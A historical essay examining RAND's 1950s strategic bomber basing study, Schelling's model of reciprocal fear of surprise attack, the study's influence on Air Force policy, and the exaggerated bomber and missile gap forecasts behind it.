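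They also assumed that somewhat under half of the 250 missiles would launch and fly properly. That leaves roughly 110 to 120, or about two for each base. A parked bomber's chance of surviving two warheads is 0.57 times 0.57, or 0.32, so the expected damage is 68 percent, close to the published 70. This reconstruction assumes that the arriving missiles are spread evenly across the bases. If missiles fail at random, some bases receive four and others none, and the expected damage is 60 to 65 percent. The analysts had a more detailed method, in which they dropped simulated bombs at random on the layouts of real bases.

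Because the formula squares the ratio, the chance of destroying the bomber depends heavily on accuracy. With a CEP of 2 nautical miles, which Air Force intelligence thought possible but unlikely, a single warhead has a 97 percent chance. With a CEP of 10, two warheads have only about a 25 percent chance. The 70 percent estimate therefore depended on a guess about the accuracy of an unbuilt missile and a forecast of how many the Soviet Union would have.

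The same squared term made shelters attractive. In the 1954 paper, a half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 3 nautical miles had a lethal radius of 17,400 feet against a bomber in the open, giving a kill probability of about 47 percent. A concrete shelter that could withstand 55 pounds per square inch of blast pressure reduced the radius to 3,600 feet and the probability to less than 3 percent. Adding bases was much less efficient, because the Soviet Union could match each new base with a few more missiles. By 1956 the analysts were proposing shelters that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch, at about $1.6 million for each B-52. The Soviet Union would need 16,800 of the expected missiles to destroy 80 percent of a force sheltered this way.

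Shelters could not adequately protect aircraft from an accurate bomber. Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that one 25-megaton bomb, dropped with a CEP of 1,500 feet, would destroy about half of the 65 aircraft on their best-protected base. SAC's crews therefore had to stay under cover when missiles arrived but take off before bombers arrived. An attacker could exploit this by using missiles first. In the 1956 calculations, fallout from a 500-missile attack would keep crews at half the bases in their shelters for about two hours or more, and Soviet bombers would reach over a third of the bases before the aircraft could leave. The analysts proposed washing the fallout off the pavement with a moving film of water.

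### The same money spent in different ways

RAND's analysts then compared ways to spend an extra $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of what the Air Force planned to spend on SAC and its defense. They judged the options mainly by the share of Soviet urban targets SAC could destroy after a surprise attack by 250 missiles and 300 bombers, rather than by the cost of destroying industrial targets, as they had before.

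The Air Force could buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers with the money. At SAC's current readiness, the enlarged force would destroy at most 8 percent of the targets, because nearly all the new aircraft would be on the ground with the old ones. Keeping more aircraft in the air would raise the share aloft from 4 to only 9 percent. Spreading SAC over 126 bases would double the number of bombers that survived a 300-bomber attack, but a somewhat larger attack would wipe out the gain.

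The recommended program combined about 50 measures. It included radar facing south, bases well inside the radar network, faster takeoffs, shelters, and several hundred airfields where surviving bombers could refuel and regroup. It also included a simple alarm to alert every base as soon as a nuclear bomb exploded at any of them. With this program, SAC could destroy 85 percent of the targets.

That figure depended on shelters nobody had tested and on a plan for regrouping the bombers that SAC had never practiced. The ranking was more robust. The analysts repeated the comparison with stronger and weaker Soviet forces, and in every case it was worth spending about 5 percent of the budget on protection. They declined to say how many bombers the country needed, because that would have required much more confidence about Soviet strength.

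### The hurdles a retaliatory force must clear

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Many commentators thought a "balance of terror" already made nuclear war almost impossible, since each side could destroy the other. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that they were counting the weapons each side had before an attack rather than those that would survive it. RAND printed the essay at the end of 1958, and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version early the next year.

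One of Wohlstetter's examples came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were far apart and in extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. That estimate follows if the attacker aims 1,000 missiles at each bomber and each missile has only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying it.

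Survival was only one of six hurdles that he said a retaliatory force had to clear:

1. It must operate safely in peacetime at a cost the country can sustain. Missiles on trucks would be hard to hit, but allied governments would object to having them on European roads.
2. It must survive the attack. Bombers on ground alert inside a radar network do well against other bombers, less well against ICBMs, and badly against missiles launched from the sea.
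3. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines are hard to find, but the enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy command centers.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission. Most of SAC's bombers would still need some help from overseas bases in the early 1960s.
5. It must get past fighters and defensive missiles. Engineers had made the new Minuteman and Polaris missiles small so that they were easy to disperse or move, which left less room for decoys.
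6. It must destroy targets that the enemy has sheltered or evacuated. Five half-megaton warheads might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but about 60 would be necessary if they had good blast shelters.

A force that fails at any one of these hurdles does not deter. Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. Keeping bombers in the air helps them survive, but it costs so much that the Air Force can afford fewer of them, and a smaller force has more trouble getting past air defenses.

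Wohlstetter complained that Western writers ignored these difficulties by assuming "Western-preferred Soviet strategies," such as a mass attack over the Arctic that would set off every alarm. He also warned against trusting forecasts about new weapons. RAND colleagues had reviewed old predictions and found that the estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

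It was harder to establish how much retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. The diplomat George Kennan called the American concern with surprise attack obsessive, and it was reasonable to doubt that any Soviet leader would risk even a few hydrogen bombs on Moscow. Wohlstetter answered that leaders compare risks. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and a government that feared an American attack or the collapse of its empire might think striking first was less dangerous. The 1956 report had made a similar point about Japan, whose planners thought their chances at Pearl Harbor were about even and went ahead.

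These arguments rest on history and psychology, and the calculations about the vulnerability of airfields could not settle them. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) admitted that no exact line separated enough destruction from too little. But they thought that threatening ten million Soviet deaths would not be enough in some crises, and that the United States should be able to threaten many times that number.

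### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Yale, approached surprise attack differently, asking how two governments that both preferred peace could still end up at war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to build a model in which each side's fear of the other's fear made an attack more likely. He reprinted the paper in a book two years later.

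The paper opens with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gives values to the possible outcomes. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Neither side has a reason to attack if it is sure the other will wait, because peace is worth twice as much as a successful surprise attack.

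He then supposed that each side had some chance, P, of attacking through a mistake or an irrational decision. A side that waits gets 1 if there is no attack and −0.5 if there is one. A side that strikes first gets 0.5 if it achieves surprise and 0 if the other side was attacking anyway. The table gives the average value of each choice, leaving out a side's own chance of attacking by mistake because it does not affect which choice is better.

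| Chance that the other side attacks anyway | Value of waiting | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Both sides should wait when each has less than a 0.5 chance of attacking, but a government that wants peace should attack when the other side's chance is higher. Even if only one side is that unreliable, the other will attack in self-defense, and the unreliable side, knowing this, will attack too.

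The limit depends on how much a surprise attack achieves. Let a successful surprise be worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − hP, and striking is worth h(1 − P), so waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − h. If a first strike can nearly disarm the other side, h might be 0.9, and a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack is enough to start a war. If both sides have well-protected forces, h might be 0.1, and the chance would have to reach 90 percent. These figures are arbitrary, but they show that the two sides can tolerate more suspicion and error when a first strike can accomplish less.

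This game produced either peace or certain war, not the gradual buildup of fear that Schelling was looking for. He therefore built a second model around warning systems, as *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) describes. A more sensitive system is better at detecting a real attack but also more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a war. In the model, each side keeps adjusting its own chance of a mistaken attack in response to the other's.

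Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a point for every one-point rise in the other's. If one side's chance first rises by one point, the other's reaction leads it to add a quarter of a point, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total increase of one and a third points. If each side instead reacts by 1.2 points for every one, the increases grow without limit. In Schelling's terms, the balance is stable when the product of the two reactions is less than 1. Wilson traces this test to the models of national income that Schelling had worked on as a young economist.

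### Why each side should want the other to be safe

RAND's strategists soon combined Wohlstetter's work with Schelling's. Wilson found that Schelling's paper, written in London, did not distinguish between first and second strikes, and that the word "stability" first appeared in Wohlstetter's notes just after the paper circulated at RAND in the spring of 1958. Schelling then spent a year at RAND. By December he was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

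Wilson concludes that strategists attached the idea of stability to policies they had already chosen. He makes a good case about the model and the vocabulary, but RAND already had much of the reasoning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had described two trigger-happy governments in 1954, and the 1956 report called the possibility of protecting SAC the most important element of stability in the military situation. Schelling's model made it easier to see how that reasoning applied to both sides.

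The study led to the conclusion that the United States is safer when Soviet forces are safe too, which would have seemed strange to a planner in 1951. If Soviet leaders fear that an American attack could disarm them, they have a reason to strike first. Schelling compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a country might gain by improving its enemy's warning system or by visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

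The argument also changed the case for disarmament. Schelling pointed out that limiting the number of missiles, usually thought to make both sides safer, could make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has the same number of missiles, and a first strike destroys 90 percent of the other side's. If both have 1,000, the victim has 100 left to retaliate with. If both have 20, it has two left, and an enemy that has hidden a few extra missiles might destroy those as well.

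Some ways of protecting a force are better than others by this standard. Shelters limit the damage from a surprise attack and don't require anyone to act quickly. Keeping bombers ready to take off within minutes also protects them, but it increases the chance that a false alarm will start a war. Wohlstetter acknowledged this trade-off and defended the "fail-safe" procedure as a way to ease it. Bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received a further order to attack, so a radio failure would send them home rather than to their targets.

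He was also wary of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They would be close enough to the Soviet Union to threaten a first strike but too exposed to survive a Soviet one, so they might provoke a Soviet attack rather than deter it.

RAND's analysts did not apply this reasoning consistently to American weapons. In 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman wanted large, accurate bombs for counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's military forces, because the Soviet Union might put its own bombers in shelters. Five years later Wohlstetter and Rowen still wanted bigger and more accurate missiles, along with better reconnaissance to find Soviet forces. If deterrence failed, destroying Soviet weapons on the ground could save many American lives, which was a serious reason to want these capabilities. But Soviet leaders could not be sure that the United States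 would use such weapons only after an attack. In Schelling's model, the same missiles make an American first strike more valuable, which gives the Soviet Union more reason to strike first.

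## Did the study change Air Force policy, and did the calculation do it?

By the end of 1955 the Air Force had accepted the study's main recommendation, to use overseas bases mostly for refueling. But it had begun moving in that direction before RAND issued the full report, and it took much longer to protect its bombers at home. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) includes accounts by two participants: a chapter by Henry Rowen, one of the report's authors, and a 1968 letter from Albert Wohlstetter to the British military historian Michael Howard. Both men had a stake in the study's reputation, so their accounts need checking against documents from the time.

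### Ninety briefings and a committee

Wohlstetter told Howard that the analysts knew the main results in outline by the start of 1952 and spent the next fifteen months checking them and designing remedies. General Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, asked them in 1952 to speed up the work, according to RAND's 1956 report, and they issued a summary in March 1953. The results shocked even RAND's managers. Wohlstetter remembered briefing them at the end of 1953, but the summary was nine months old by then, so he probably meant 1952.

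The group gave more than 90 briefings, many of them to officers who specialized in war plans and operations. Rowen describes these as long two-way exchanges in which the analysts learned as much as they taught. The analysts also held back some of their worst findings from large audiences and from the printed report. The lightest Soviet attack they analyzed used only 30 small bombs, a fraction of the stockpile that Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have, so it would have been hard to argue that RAND was exaggerating the threat.

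The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in Washington, set up a special committee of officers from plans, logistics, operations and other branches, which reviewed the work for months and reported in September 1953. Wohlstetter says these officers were not at all eager to accept the conclusions. RAND later listed their report among several studies that had found SAC vulnerable to a devastating attack. Another study on the list, from the Air Force's Air Defense Command, was dated two weeks before RAND's summary, so at least one other organization was looking at the problem.

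Wohlstetter argued that the study must have been new to receive so much attention and sound to survive the scrutiny. Its reception is good evidence that the analysts persuaded many officers that SAC was vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the Air Force acted because the analysts had persuaded them.

### What the Air Force did, and when

In the 1960s, the political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith made the strongest independent case for the study's influence, presenting it as a model of outside advice that changed policy. Such examples call for caution. *The influence of analysis on U.S. defense policy* (DeLeon, 1985) reexamined several defense decisions that analysis seemed to have shaped and concluded that it had mattered much less than people first thought. The sequence of events varies considerably between recommendations.

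| Measure | RAND's proposal | Air Force action |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases mainly for refueling | 1953 summary | In use for some medium-bomber wings by April 1954, generally accepted by the end of 1955 |
| Bombers turn back unless they receive an order to attack | September 1956 | SAC adopts the procedure by spring 1958 |
| More bombers ready for quick takeoff | 1954 and 1956 reports | Regular ground alert from October 1957 |
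| Blast shelters | 1954 paper, 1956 report | None for bombers, but underground silos for Minuteman missiles in the early 1960s |

The record on refueling bases is the hardest to interpret. In their April 1954 report, Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force's plans were already moving closer to the system they preferred. The Air Force planned for its heavy B-36s to stop at overseas bases only on the way to and from their targets, much as RAND wanted the B-47s to do. Its planned base sites covered most of the regions RAND thought desirable. The analysts even argued that carrying out their recommendation would be easier than finishing the old program. They attributed the change of plan to the growing Soviet stockpile of atomic bombs and did not credit their own briefings.

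This is weaker evidence against RAND's influence than it seems, because the analysts had been circulating their results for a year or more by then, and their briefings may have caused some of the movement the analysts described. They also had a reason to be tactful, since a general is easier to persuade when he hears that his plans are nearly right. The most plausible reading is that the Air Force already had the technique of using refueling bases for its heavy bombers, and that the study gave it reasons to extend the technique to the B-47s, which made up most of the force.

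The evidence is clearer for the fail-safe procedure. SAC's existing plan relied on recall, meaning that bombers that took off on a warning would continue to their targets unless a radio message stopped them. The 1956 report recommended that they turn back unless a message told them to continue. In the fall of 1957 SAC tested recall in an exercise called Fresh Approach, and Rowen quotes the results for ten aircraft. None of them received the message on long-range high-frequency radio. One aircraft's radio had failed, and one crew was not listening on the right frequencies. All ten received a message on short-range radio, but only on their way home from their simulated attacks. SAC adopted fail-safe by the following spring.

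RAND's analysts deserve much of the credit for that procedure, which they proposed well before the test. Wohlstetter remembered warning SAC that a failed recall would be one of the worst ways to start a third world war. But neither the proposal nor the test required a model of a whole campaign. The analysts thought through what would happen when a radio failed, and SAC confirmed the danger by flying the mission.

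Ground alert is harder to attribute to RAND. A year before SAC began regular alerts, the 1956 report had already examined a case in which a third of SAC was on 15-minute alert. But the prospect of Soviet missiles gave the Air Force a strong reason to adopt ground alert even without RAND's work. Ramos (2022), in *The Importance of Professional Nuclear Policy Analysis*, cites a September 1958 newspaper report that American bombers in Spain were ready to take off within 15 minutes, though he adds that crews often fell short of this standard. Those bombers were also kept on alert at overseas bases, which the basing study had advised against.

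When the analysts considered shelters for bombers, civil engineers told them that a structure could withstand at most 30 to 40 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, which was too little. Wohlstetter turned to the structural engineer Paul Weidlinger, who produced a design about ten times as strong. By Rowen's account, such shelters turned out to cost too much for aircraft and for the first large, liquid-fueled missiles. They suited the Minuteman, which was much smaller and sturdier, and Weidlinger went on to design silos that could withstand nearly 1,000 pounds per square inch. The Air Force thus made lasting use of the idea for missiles, but never built the bomber shelters on which RAND's 1956 program depended.

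That program also showed how little had changed at home. Three and a half years after the summary, RAND reported that many SAC units still had practically no warning of an attack. The Air Force had plans to improve warning, speed up takeoffs and prepare for recovery after an attack, but RAND thought all of them inadequate. Starting the most urgent items would have required commitments of less than $60 million, very little compared with the cost of the bombers.

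### The war LeMay expected

Historians who doubt that RAND had much effect on SAC usually begin with Curtis LeMay, who commanded it until 1957. Fred Kaplan, David Alan Rosenberg and Marc Trachtenberg have all stressed that LeMay expected to strike first if war was coming. Rosenberg published the record of a 1954 briefing at which LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war, but thought the United States would not hesitate to strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough. Kaplan writes that Robert Sprague, a member of a civilian panel on national defense, visited SAC in 1957 and was alarmed at how few bombers could take off in time to escape an attack. LeMay told him that American reconnaissance aircraft would see the Soviet Union preparing to attack, and that SAC would destroy the Soviet bombers before they left the ground.

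Kaplan relied on Sprague's memory of a private conversation more than twenty years earlier, so the exact words are uncertain. But the way SAC kept its aircraft is consistent with the story. Wohlstetter's letter describes bombers that were normally partly dismantled for maintenance, so SAC could launch a very large share of them with a day or two of notice, but very few in the first six hours. Many crews also had to collect their bombs from storage sites far from their home bases and then coordinate with slow tankers. Fred Hoffman, who co-wrote the report, joked that the analysts had to prop SAC up after each obstacle so they could knock it down at the next one.

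These arrangements made sense for a force that would choose when the war began. A commander who expected to strike first would worry about getting as many bombers as possible to their targets and have less interest in paying to protect them on the ground. In 1956 LeMay was asking Congress for more B-52s. RAND thought such spending would add little to retaliation while the bombers remained exposed.

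LeMay's outlook may also explain which recommendations SAC accepted. Refueling bases and faster takeoffs help a force whether it strikes first or second. The fail-safe procedure let a commander launch early on an uncertain warning without committing himself to war. SAC did much less about bomber shelters and a network of airfields for regrouping survivors, which mainly help a force that has already been hit. Cost would also explain some of this difference.

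Trachtenberg argues that President Eisenhower, like LeMay, took seriously the possibility of striking first when a Soviet attack seemed imminent. But other officials accepted the aim of surviving an attack. RAND quoted Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, as saying that the deterrent must be able to react with devastating power even after a sudden atomic attack. Civilian leaders could therefore endorse RAND's criterion while LeMay, who commanded the bombers, planned around a different one.

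### Warnings before 1952

Quarles was repeating an old idea. General Arnold had written in 1946 that the country's first defense was the ability to retaliate after the hardest blow an enemy could deliver, and a presidential commission on air policy said much the same in January 1948. If the Air Force already wanted a force that could survive an attack, it can't have gotten that goal from the study.

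Howard went further in the account of nuclear strategy that prompted Wohlstetter's letter, crediting a few academics of the 1940s with the whole concept of a stable balance between forces that could strike back after an attack. Wohlstetter had an interest in disputing this, but the passages he quotes support him. The economist Jacob Viner argued in November 1945 that surprise would matter little in an atomic war, because it would make no difference if one country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon. He assumed that atomic bombs would always be too scarce to use on anything smaller than a city. He also thought no country would be foolish enough to concentrate its bombs and the means of delivering them at a few vulnerable places. By 1956 SAC had concentrated its aircraft in much this way, with about 120 bombers and tankers on some bases.

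Bernard Brodie, a strategist who later joined RAND, borrowed from Viner in the 1946 book *The Absolute Weapon*. He saw that armed forces would need to be able to keep fighting after losing the cities that supplied them. But he doubted that bombing alone could stop retaliation, because the Allies had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on German V-1 and V-2 launching sites without putting them out of action. He conceded that atomic bombs might make a difference but did not pursue the point.

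Some physicists came closer, though not consistently. In 1944, a committee of scientists from the atomic bomb project compared nuclear powers to two men with machine guns in a room 100 feet square, where the one who fired first would survive. The same report described a war in which a country whose cities had been destroyed destroyed the attacker's cities the next day. This contradicts the comparison, in which the man who is shot first cannot fire back. The chemist Irving Langmuir imagined an attack large enough to prevent retaliation, but he thought it would take 300,000 bombs, enough to cover the whole United States. The basing study reached a similar result with 120 bombs because it aimed them at airfields.

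In congressional hearings in 1949, the Navy, the Air Force's rival, attacked the B-36 program in every way it could. It questioned whether the bombers would reach their targets and how much damage their bombs would do. But according to Wohlstetter, even the Navy never mentioned that an enemy might destroy the bombers before they took off.

By September 1951 Brodie had changed his emphasis. According to Ramos, he called for a less vulnerable force that the United States could hold in reserve and use for bargaining, in an internal RAND paper, "Must We Shoot from the Hip?" The basing study had begun that summer and had no results yet, so Brodie had come to worry about the force's vulnerability without its calculations, by asking what the United States would want to do with its bombers during a war.

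RAND also drew on the memory of Pearl Harbor, where Japan had caught an American fleet in port and aircraft on the ground. Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian who was married to Albert, was studying the attack in the 1950s. RAND's 1956 report used her research to describe an Army staff conference in November 1941, less than two weeks before the attack, at which officers thought Japan unlikely to go to war because the risks were too great. The comparison was a good reason to take surprise attack seriously, but every senior American officer already remembered Pearl Harbor, and they had still crowded the atomic force onto a few airfields.

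### What only the joint calculation could show

The basic finding about vulnerability did not need much mathematics. Anyone who compared the number of SAC's home bases with the expected number of Soviet bombs could see that the bombers were in danger without enough warning. Wohlstetter wrote in 1968 that the results seemed painfully obvious by then.

More calculation alone would not have revealed the danger either. RAND had already produced large, careful studies that matched American bombers against Soviet defenses and Soviet bombers against American defenses. When analysts included SAC's bases among the Soviet targets, they treated them as part of a massive raid on cities and industry. Such a raid might involve 500 to 1,000 bombers and would set off every alarm, so SAC would have plenty of time to leave. Wohlstetter said these studies had the same "tunnel vision" as the military plans.

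His group asked instead what a Soviet planner would do if he mainly wanted to destroy SAC. The planner would notice that the Air Force had placed its radar mainly to protect the industrial Northeast, while SAC's bases were mostly in the South and West, where the weather was better for training. Changing the question did more to reveal the danger than any improvement in technique, and the analysts could then measure the danger with the data and methods of the earlier studies.

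They also needed accurate facts about how SAC operated, which outsiders often got wrong. The French writer Raymond Aron believed that B-47s used 300 or 400 bases. Two American authors wrote that a third of SAC was armed and in the air at all times. Even P. M. S. Blackett, who had insisted on real operating data during the Second World War, later supposed that short-range fighter-bombers kept up a continuous airborne alert. All three claims were false. Aron's error matters because an attacker with 120 bombs could put four on each of 30 bases, but would leave at least 230 of 350 bases untouched.

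The joint calculation contributed most to the choice of a remedy. The Air Force already knew that range was expensive, and Vandenberg had used this to argue for overseas bases in Senate testimony that Wohlstetter and Rowen quoted. The danger of a Soviet attack was an argument for bringing every bomber back to the United States. Neither argument showed how much extra range was worth paying for to make the bombers safer.

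The analysts could work out how best to protect the bomber force only by putting tanker costs, bomber losses and base damage into the same calculation. Nobody could have guessed from the memory of Pearl Harbor that landing to refuel would cost so much less than either alternative. Brodie had argued for a protected force, but his argument was no help in choosing how to protect it.

Calculation was also a means of persuasion. Wohlstetter thought his group could never have convinced many officers who had guessed the opposite answer by offering a guess of its own, even a correct one. Officers could check the assumptions about takeoff times or fuel hydrants against their experience, and the committee spent months doing so. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a 2021 review of 264 RAND reports on attacking and defending air bases, concluded that RAND's greatest contribution was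 to let planners assess the value of different measures systematically. This is RAND's judgment of its own work, but the evidence supports it in the case of the choice between refueling systems.

### Bases and ideas

The effect on basing did not last long. The Air Force was retiring the B-47 by the mid-1960s, and the remaining B-52s waited on American bases and relied on KC-135 jet tankers for aerial refueling. The basing study had ranked that arrangement well behind ground refueling, even for the B-52. This does not make the study wrong, since the analysts had left long-range missiles out of it. SAC kept the advice to station bombers at home but dropped much of the advice about landing to refuel, which was the more original result of the cost calculations.

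The study had a wider effect through its distinction between the forces a country owns and those that would survive an attack. Wohlstetter insisted that his group had not started with a theory of deterrence but had developed one from two years of work on logistics, radar and bomber routes. Once he had stated the theory, however, others could use it without repeating that work. Ramos credits RAND analysts who visited the Livermore weapons laboratory with pressing its physicists for much smaller warheads, so that the United States could put them on weapons more likely to survive an attack. He links this to the Polaris submarine missile, although his dates are imprecise and the Navy had its own reasons for wanting a missile at sea.

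Most readers met the argument in Wohlstetter's *Foreign Affairs* article, which left out the campaign calculations, and some took a simpler message from it than he intended. A General Smith cited the article as an example of writing that played down overseas bases. Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that this was a misunderstanding. In the longer version of the article, he had argued that such bases were a poor place to keep a force meant to survive a surprise attack but remained important for limited wars.

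## Was the Soviet threat in the calculations real?

The threat was largely real for 1956 and greatly exaggerated for 1961. RAND's simulated raids for 1956 relied mainly on older bombers that the Soviet Union had in large numbers. For 1961, the analysts assumed the Soviet Union would have far more heavy bombers than it did, and 250 intercontinental missiles when it had four launchers.

RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious. RAND stated that it credited the Soviet Union with no more capability than American intelligence did, and generally with considerably less. The table compares RAND's assumptions with the intelligence forecasts and with later findings. The bomber figures come from *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The missile figures come from an internal CIA study reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

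| Soviet force | RAND's simulated attacks for 1961 | Intelligence forecast | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 300 or 500 | 700 by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, about 100 Bears in service |
| Intercontinental missiles | 250, fired together | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 launchers in mid-1961 |

The 1956 raids were more plausible. In January of that year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,145 long-range bombers. Of these, 760 were Bulls, copies of the American B-29, and only about 75 were Bears and Bisons. RAND's raid of 148 bombers used about 100 Bulls and 50 Bears and Bisons, so only about a third of it depended on aircraft that the agencies were overcounting. The Bulls could just reach North America on a one-way flight, and RAND assumed that their crews would fly on to neutral territory or meet submarines.

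### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States, creating a "bomber gap." At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new four-engine jet, in one group of ten and two of nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had shown. According to the CIA history, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once and were probably all the Bisons in existence. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, cautions that nobody had confirmed this story.

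The forecasts also depended on an estimate of how many Bisons the Moscow factory could produce. Air Force analysts worked out its floor space from captured German photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers became faster at the rate American aircraft makers expected, and that a second factory would open. They also believed that Soviet leaders wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. In March 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They admitted that they could not be confident of this and that Soviet leaders might concentrate on missiles instead.

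CIA economists found a flaw in the Air Force's estimate of Soviet Bison bomber production by studying the bombers' tail numbers. The Air Force assumed the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. But the numbers in photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building them in batches of five, which cut the estimated output in half.

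The U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that the first flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. There might have been some elsewhere. By 1958 the intelligence agencies had brought their forecasts close to reality. RAND issued its report less than two months after those first flights, when very few people outside the agencies knew that the U-2 existed.

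### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November, U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The Air Force planned to have only 65 Atlas ICBMs by 1961, and the expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap." Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. Its analysts still assumed the same Soviet intentions after their bomber forecast proved wrong.

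By August 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, said a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He thought the CIA must have missed some Soviet tests. The better explanation was that the Soviet Union was not close to deploying many missiles. The intelligence agencies were slow to accept this because they could not be sure they had detected every test. The forecasts they approved in February 1960 were lower but still much too high.

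| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Army and Navy intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have only about 50 missiles by mid-1961. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took this estimate seriously, partly because the Army and Navy would gain if Congress spent less on the Air Force.

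The U-2 flights could not settle the argument, because analysts needed to see nearly every possible site to conclude that missiles were absent. The planes had photographed the main test sites but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles, and the flights ended after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. That August, the first successful satellite in the CIA's Corona program returned more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights.

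Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. By September, American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union for the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBM was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it could not hold its fuel for long and needed an enormous amount of support equipment. The Soviet Union therefore deployed very few and worked on better designs.

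RAND's analysts learned little of this debate. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its national estimates to contractors, and RAND received only the Air Force's higher figures. Kaplan says the analysts thought they were being more than reasonable when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Because the range they tested did not include the true number, the tests could not show whether their conclusions held for it.

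Under RAND's own method and its analysts' assumptions about missile reliability and accuracy, 250 missiles would have damaged 70 percent of the force, while four would have damaged between 1 and 2 percent. Twenty-five missiles, the top of the September 1961 range, would have damaged less than 10 percent.

The danger from bombers depended less on numbers. The smallest Soviet raid RAND modeled for 1956 used 56 aircraft, and one bomb could wreck a whole base. The analysts were right that SAC's airfields were badly exposed, but they greatly overestimated how soon the Soviets could attack them with missiles.

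### Blackett's objection

P. M. S. Blackett, a physicist who had worked on depth charges during the Second World War, attacked this kind of reasoning in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962) quotes him as seeing "no convincing evidence" that the Soviet Union could carry out a nearly 100 percent effective first strike. He thought a less effective surprise attack would be neither sane nor attractive. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) welcomed his article and held that both sides' deterrents worked.

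Part of the objection is that the attack required close coordination. RAND's analysts allowed for breakdowns and failed bombs, but the 148 bombers in the raid had to cross the American radar lines at roughly the same time, and another 150 shorter-range aircraft had to strike American forces overseas soon afterward. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of success at each of 35 targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success at all 35 is 0.95 to the 35th power, or about 17 percent. At least one target would therefore probably escape.

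The threat also depended on whether Soviet leaders were willing to gamble, because a few surviving bombers might destroy several Soviet cities. RAND answered that making an attack "somewhat of a gamble" was not enough to deter it, since Soviet leaders would weigh the size of the gamble against their alternatives. In RAND's simulations, the attackers also reduced their risk by sending several bombers to each target and following up with more waves.

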